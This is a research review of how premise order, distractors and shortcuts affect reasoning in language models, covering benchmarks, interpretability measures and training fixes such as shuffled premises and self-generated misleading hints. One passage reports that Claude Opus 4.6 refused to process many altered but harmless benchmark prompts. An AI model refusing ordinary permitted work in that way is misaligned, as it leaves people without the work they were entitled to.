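The test could not have detected the premise-order effect that Chen and colleagues found, so this result doesn't show that the effect has gone. The original statements are already in random order, so reshuffling compares one random order with another, and neither is the forward order, in which the 2024 models did better. The question also has a shortcut. Because it is always about the two ends of the line, a single statement that puts Amy in front of somebody shows that Amy is at the front. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to link the statements together, so their order should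 hardly matter.

Each problem in the test starts with a list of everyone's names, and an earlier version accidentally listed them in the order in which the people stood. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% with the names shuffled. The sorted list gives the answer away, so this differs from putting premises in a helpful order, but it does show that a 2026 model can make use of order without being trained to.

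Jiang and Zhai also added distractors, which were statements about people outside the line. GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Most of these changes were probably not due to the distractors, because GPT-5-mini gave a different answer about 21% of the time when the researchers sent it an identical prompt twice. The distractors may account for only about 8 of the 29.4 percentage points.

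Longer reasoning helped a lot. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original versions and 82.6% on the equivalent ones. At high effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4% across all sizes up to 1,024 people, but with 2,048 people it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the equivalents. The longer line may not be the only reason for the drop, because the turned-around statements were scattered along the line at 2,048 people but were all about the same end of it at smaller sizes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B got nearly all the answers it finished right, but it often used up its budget of 24,000 tokens before finishing. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the equivalents.

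The researchers then tried to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to overcome the weakness. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example problems with their answers, raised its accuracy to 100% on the relations it practiced, such as arrival order and seniority. It barely improved accuracy on "in front of" and "behind", which the training left out. Reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each prompt, also left out those words, but accuracy on them rose from 55.6% to 81.2% on the originals and from 53.3% to 75.1% on the equivalents.

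Jiang and Zhai included a bonus for giving the same answer to different versions of a problem, but they found that it had no effect. The training compared only answers to the same version, and the bonus never changed which of those answers scored higher. The gains came from rewarding correct answers and did not extend to the longest lines. In lines of 256 or more people, the answers to the two versions agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often the model said "yes".

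*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, by Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), is the closest recent work to a comparison between an orderly list and a random one. Its problems list conditions of the form "either A or B" and ask whether all of them can hold at once. The researchers gave each problem to four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both in random order and in the order in which their program had built it, which often keeps related conditions together. Order made a statistically significant difference on all four types of problem they compared, so reasoning training had not eliminated its effect on these models.

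On one type, however, the models did better with the random order. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that seeing related conditions side by side led the models to commit too early to a wrong idea of the problem's structure. Changing the order also helped most models in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), where reversing the premises made them less likely to commit certain fallacies common in people.

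A model can cope well with reordering and still register the order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of number rules in 50 different orders and compared the models' internal activity. The models that solved more problems also showed more distinct activity for different orders. The rank correlation was 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 in the one with longer chains, where it was no longer statistically significant after allowing for model size. This does not show that keeping track of order improves reasoning, since better models may simply represent everything more distinctly.

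*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) applies 13 changes to competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The largest models look very stable on this test, with accuracy falling by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell far more for open-weight models, including by 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused to process many of the altered prompts.

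Only one of the 13 changes, sentence reversal, reorders whole sentences. The others include reversing the words or letters, mixing two problems together and writing the text in a zigzag grid. These can be much harder to undo. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down. For sentence reversal, Golikov and colleagues told the models that the sentences had been reversed and instructed them to restore the original text before solving the problem. A model that follows this instruction works from the original order, whereas the models in the 2024 experiments were not told that the order was unhelpful.

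## Evidence on causes and on training against the failures

Chen and colleagues name three possible causes of the premise-order effect: left-to-right text generation, the training objective, and the mix of texts in the training data. They didn't test these, but they did test a rival explanation, that models overlook information in the middle of a text. They gave PaLM 2-L problems with ten distracting rules and put all the needed rules at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. With eight needed rules, its accuracy was 68%, 67% and 67% in forward order, and 40%, 39% and 40% in reverse order. The position of the needed rules therefore explains almost none of the effect here, though the problems were at most 300 tokens long, and models may well overlook the middle of much longer texts.

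### Reading and writing from left to right

Most language models have one-way attention, which means they process each word using the words before it but not those after it. If a problem lists "If B then C" before "If A then B", the model processes the first rule without information about the second. It can look back at both rules when it writes the proof, but it can't revise how it processed the first.

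Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a related order effect by testing 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models scored 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was hardly better than with no passage. When the passage comes last, a model with one-way attention processes the options without any information from the passage.

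Ok and Lee then repeated the options after the passage, which raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Copying in the model's internal representations of the options from a passage-first run raised it to 60.5%. They also kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the options-first order they were trying to imitate, so the blocking probably did other damage too. The first two interventions are better evidence, and each recovered about half of the gap between the two orders or a little less.

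They also argue that training data is not the main cause, because the gap was about the same in models before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). But both versions of each model had learned from the same general text, in which passages may usually come before questions, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of that earlier training.

When the models wrote out intermediate steps, the gap shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The models in the 2024 logic test also wrote out their steps, so one-way attention probably explains less of their difficulty with premise order. Another reason for caution is that the 2024 prompts list the facts about Alice after all the rules, so even in forward order, a model can't determine which rules apply until it reaches the end. It could still link rules into chains as it reads, but the forward order may have helped mainly during writing,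 when the next rule the proof needed was always further down the list.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the logic test. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on if-then problems. Some models had one-way attention, and others had two-way attention within the problem statement. Two-way attention raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points when the models answered directly and 6.0 points when they wrote out steps, with wide margins of error of 7.1 and 4.9 points. The study didn't compare different orders of the same problem, so the gain may not come from handling order better.

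Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in the positions where their predictions are most confident first, rather than writing from left to right. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked such models for the answer before the reasoning. In their benchmark, the model has to find values such as "the secret key X is 7" in a long passage and put them into a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, scored 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it had to answer first. The diffusion model LLaDA fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%, because it often settled the easier reasoning text before filling in the answer.

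This experiment changes the order of the output, not the premises. Qwen's drop mostly shows how much accuracy a left-to-right model loses when it can't reason before answering. The 2024 models could reason first, so the result bears only indirectly on premise order. Writing direction also explains only part of the effect of output order. When Yu and colleagues forced LLaDA to write from left to right, it still fell only from 64.0% to 47.2%. Dream, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right one, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K, against 4% for LLaDA and 67% for Qwen, which suggests that a model's training history matters too. Giving LLaDA the 2024 logic problems in all five orders would test the effect of premise order more directly.

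### Shortcuts in arithmetic without written steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested the role of training data by controlling it completely. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b". The model had to give the value of the last variable immediately, without writing any steps. (As in GSM-DC, the answers were remainders, here after division by 23.)

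When every training problem listed its equations in the order of calculation, the model solved 100% of problems with up to five steps, the longest in training. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. To see how the model did this, Lin and colleagues copied internal values from a run on a slightly altered problem into a run on the original and checked where this affected the answer. The results indicated that the model calculated the intermediate results one at a time.

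The model did much worse when the equations were shuffled in training. On five-step problems, it scored 43% in forward order, 38% in reverse and 37% in random order. Whether an equation subtracted a variable mattered far more than the order. The model solved at least 90% of five-step problems in every order when no equation did so, but 20% or fewer when just one did.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. In the example above, a model can skip the variables and add and subtract the numbers directly: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This works whatever order the equations come in, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. But if the second equation is "b = 3 − a", the 6 and the 2 need minus signs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shuffled-order model had become fairly insensitive to order without learning to follow the steps.

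The failure also depends on scale. Lin and colleagues trained a larger GPT-2, already pretrained on ordinary text, on ten times as many five-step problem templates. It then solved 81% of randomly ordered problems when three of the four possible equations subtracted a variable, but still only 44% when all four did.

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models told to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable, whatever order the equations were in. They conclude that order matters much less than subtraction, but their results on the same kind of problem written in words don't entirely fit this. With two subtracted variables, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35% of them in forward order but 5% in reverse.

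Since these models wrote no steps, the shortcut can't fully explain the errors in the 2023 and 2024 experiments. It does resemble two patterns behind those errors: using every number in a problem and using the numbers in the order they appear. But Lin's problems contained no distractors, so a link between the shortcut and distraction is still a guess.

### How distinctly models represent order

Tao's study found that better models represent different orders of the same problem less similarly. This is surprising, because if models fail by paying too much attention to order, one might expect better models to represent all orders alike. In a simplified version of the test problems, a model receives the rules F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4 and must work out G(F(3)) by following 3 to 7 to −2 and ignoring the other chain. The actual problems had two or three steps and four or seven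 irrelevant chains. Tao wrote 100 problems for each of three settings and presented each problem in the same 50 orders.

For every prompt, Tao averaged the model's internal activity over all the tokens to get a single vector. Let *h(t,p)* be the vector for problem *t* in order *p*, *μ(p)* the average over all problems in that order, and *μ* the average over everything. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

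ratio = average of |*μ(p)* − *μ*|² / average of |*h(t,p)* − *μ(p)*|².

The ratio divides how much a model's activity varies between different orders by how much it varies between different problems in the same order. Tao averaged the ratio over each model's layers and compared it with accuracy across the 16 models. After allowing for model size, the rank correlations in the three settings were 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47.

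Tao didn't alter the representations to see whether accuracy changed, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Many of the 16 models are closely related, including seven from the Qwen2.5 family, so there are fewer than 16 independent cases. The ratio can rise because a model represents different problems more similarly, even if it doesn't separate the orders any better. It may also reflect a superficial difference, since each order puts the letters F and G in a particular sequence. Accuracy is averaged over all 50 orders, so the study doesn't show whether reordering affected the models with high ratios less.

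### Training on reordered premises and proofs

If fixed orders in the training data contribute to the problem, adding other orders should help. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* tests this in two ways. The simpler one adds a copy of each training problem with its premises shuffled and its conclusion and label (such as "true" or "false") unchanged.

Reordering a proof is harder because some steps depend on others. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each problem and record which premises and earlier steps each step used. A program then used these records to build a dependency graph and generate new orders that kept every step after the steps it relied on. For example, if step 1 derives X, step 2 derives Y from other premises, and step 3 combines X and Y, then steps 1 and 2 can trade places but step 3 has to stay last. Shuffling the steps without regard to the graph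 lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3 8B on shuffled problems in the FOLIO dataset from 76.9% to 69.2%.

The table gives average accuracy on three logic datasets, in percent, for models that output only a label.

| Model | Ordinary training, original order | Ordinary training, shuffled order | With shuffled premises, original order | With shuffled premises, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
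| Llama 2 13B | 54.9 | 52.9 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 58.7 | 58.4 |

Training on shuffled premises raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points. The gain doesn't seem to come just from longer training, because shuffling also gave higher accuracy on RuleTaker, one of the three datasets, after equal numbers of training steps. But part of Mistral's 14-point gain may come from fixing a training run that went badly, since ordinary training had left it slightly worse than no training at all (45.8% on the original order).

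The scores rose about as much on the original order as on the shuffled one. The method made the models better at these datasets, but there is little sign that it made them less sensitive to premise order. The order effect was small in these models to begin with, and it shrank clearly only for Llama 2. For Llama 3, the gap between the two orders grew from 1.1 to 1.7 points.

Reordering proof steps added another 1 to 5 points on average when training already included written solutions. Combining both kinds of shuffling did worse than reordering the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. The researchers suspect that changing two things at once made the examples too hard to learn from.

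They trained and tested each model on a single dataset, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to another kind of logic problem, let alone to mathematics. Jiang and Zhai's fine-tuned model barely improved on the relations left out of its training, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

### Training against evolving distractions

Models can also be trained on distractors, as in GSM-DC, but a fixed set becomes less useful once the model has learned to handle it. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have the model keep producing new ones. The same model acts as an adversary, which writes a plausible but misleading hint for a maths problem, and as a reasoner, which tries to solve the problem with and without the hint.

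For each problem, the reasoner makes eight attempts without a hint, the adversary writes two hints, and the reasoner makes eight attempts with each. The adversary's reward is

(share solved without the hint) − (share solved with the hint).

If the reasoner solves seven of eight attempts without a hint and three of eight with one, the adversary's reward is 0.5. If the reasoner solves only one of eight without a hint, the adversary's reward can't exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gains most by misleading the reasoner on problems the reasoner can otherwise solve. The reasoner earns reward for correct answers, with or without hints, so both roles improve together.

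The hints usually begin with something true and then make an unjustified leap. One problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 keep their value when read in the smallest base that allows their digits. (In base 8, 72 becomes 58, so it doesn't count.) The answer is 279, made up of the single-digit numbers and those containing a 9, but the hint suggests counting only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The hints also mislead other models. Those from a model with 4 billion parameters lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average score across seven sets of problems from 78.4% to 73.2%.

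This training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven maths benchmarks, tested without hints, from 47.8% to 58.0%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods with the same training budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%. Fixed hints, including a set written by Gemini 3 Flash, also helped, but less. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the hints lowered the reasoner's success rate by more than 5 points. With fixed hints the model wrote for itself beforehand, this share fell from 8.7% of steps in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second, while with evolving hints it rose from 18.4% to 20.4%.

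To see whether the benefit carried over, they had Gemini 3 Flash add distractors to three other benchmarks. The table shows how many points accuracy fell as a result.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| GSMIR (school maths) | 2.96 | 3.05 |

The improvement on MMLU is impressive because the training used only maths problems and a different kind of distraction. By contrast, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.1 points in three models trained with helpful hints. But the comparison doesn't include the two standard methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

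The training made no difference on GSMIR, which adds related but irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems and is the closest of the three to the 2023 experiment. The model had only about 3 points to regain, so there was little room for improvement. Learning to reject bad advice may also do little to help with facts that are true but irrelevant. A model can find the error in a misleading hint by checking the mathematics, but the statement that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station contains no error.
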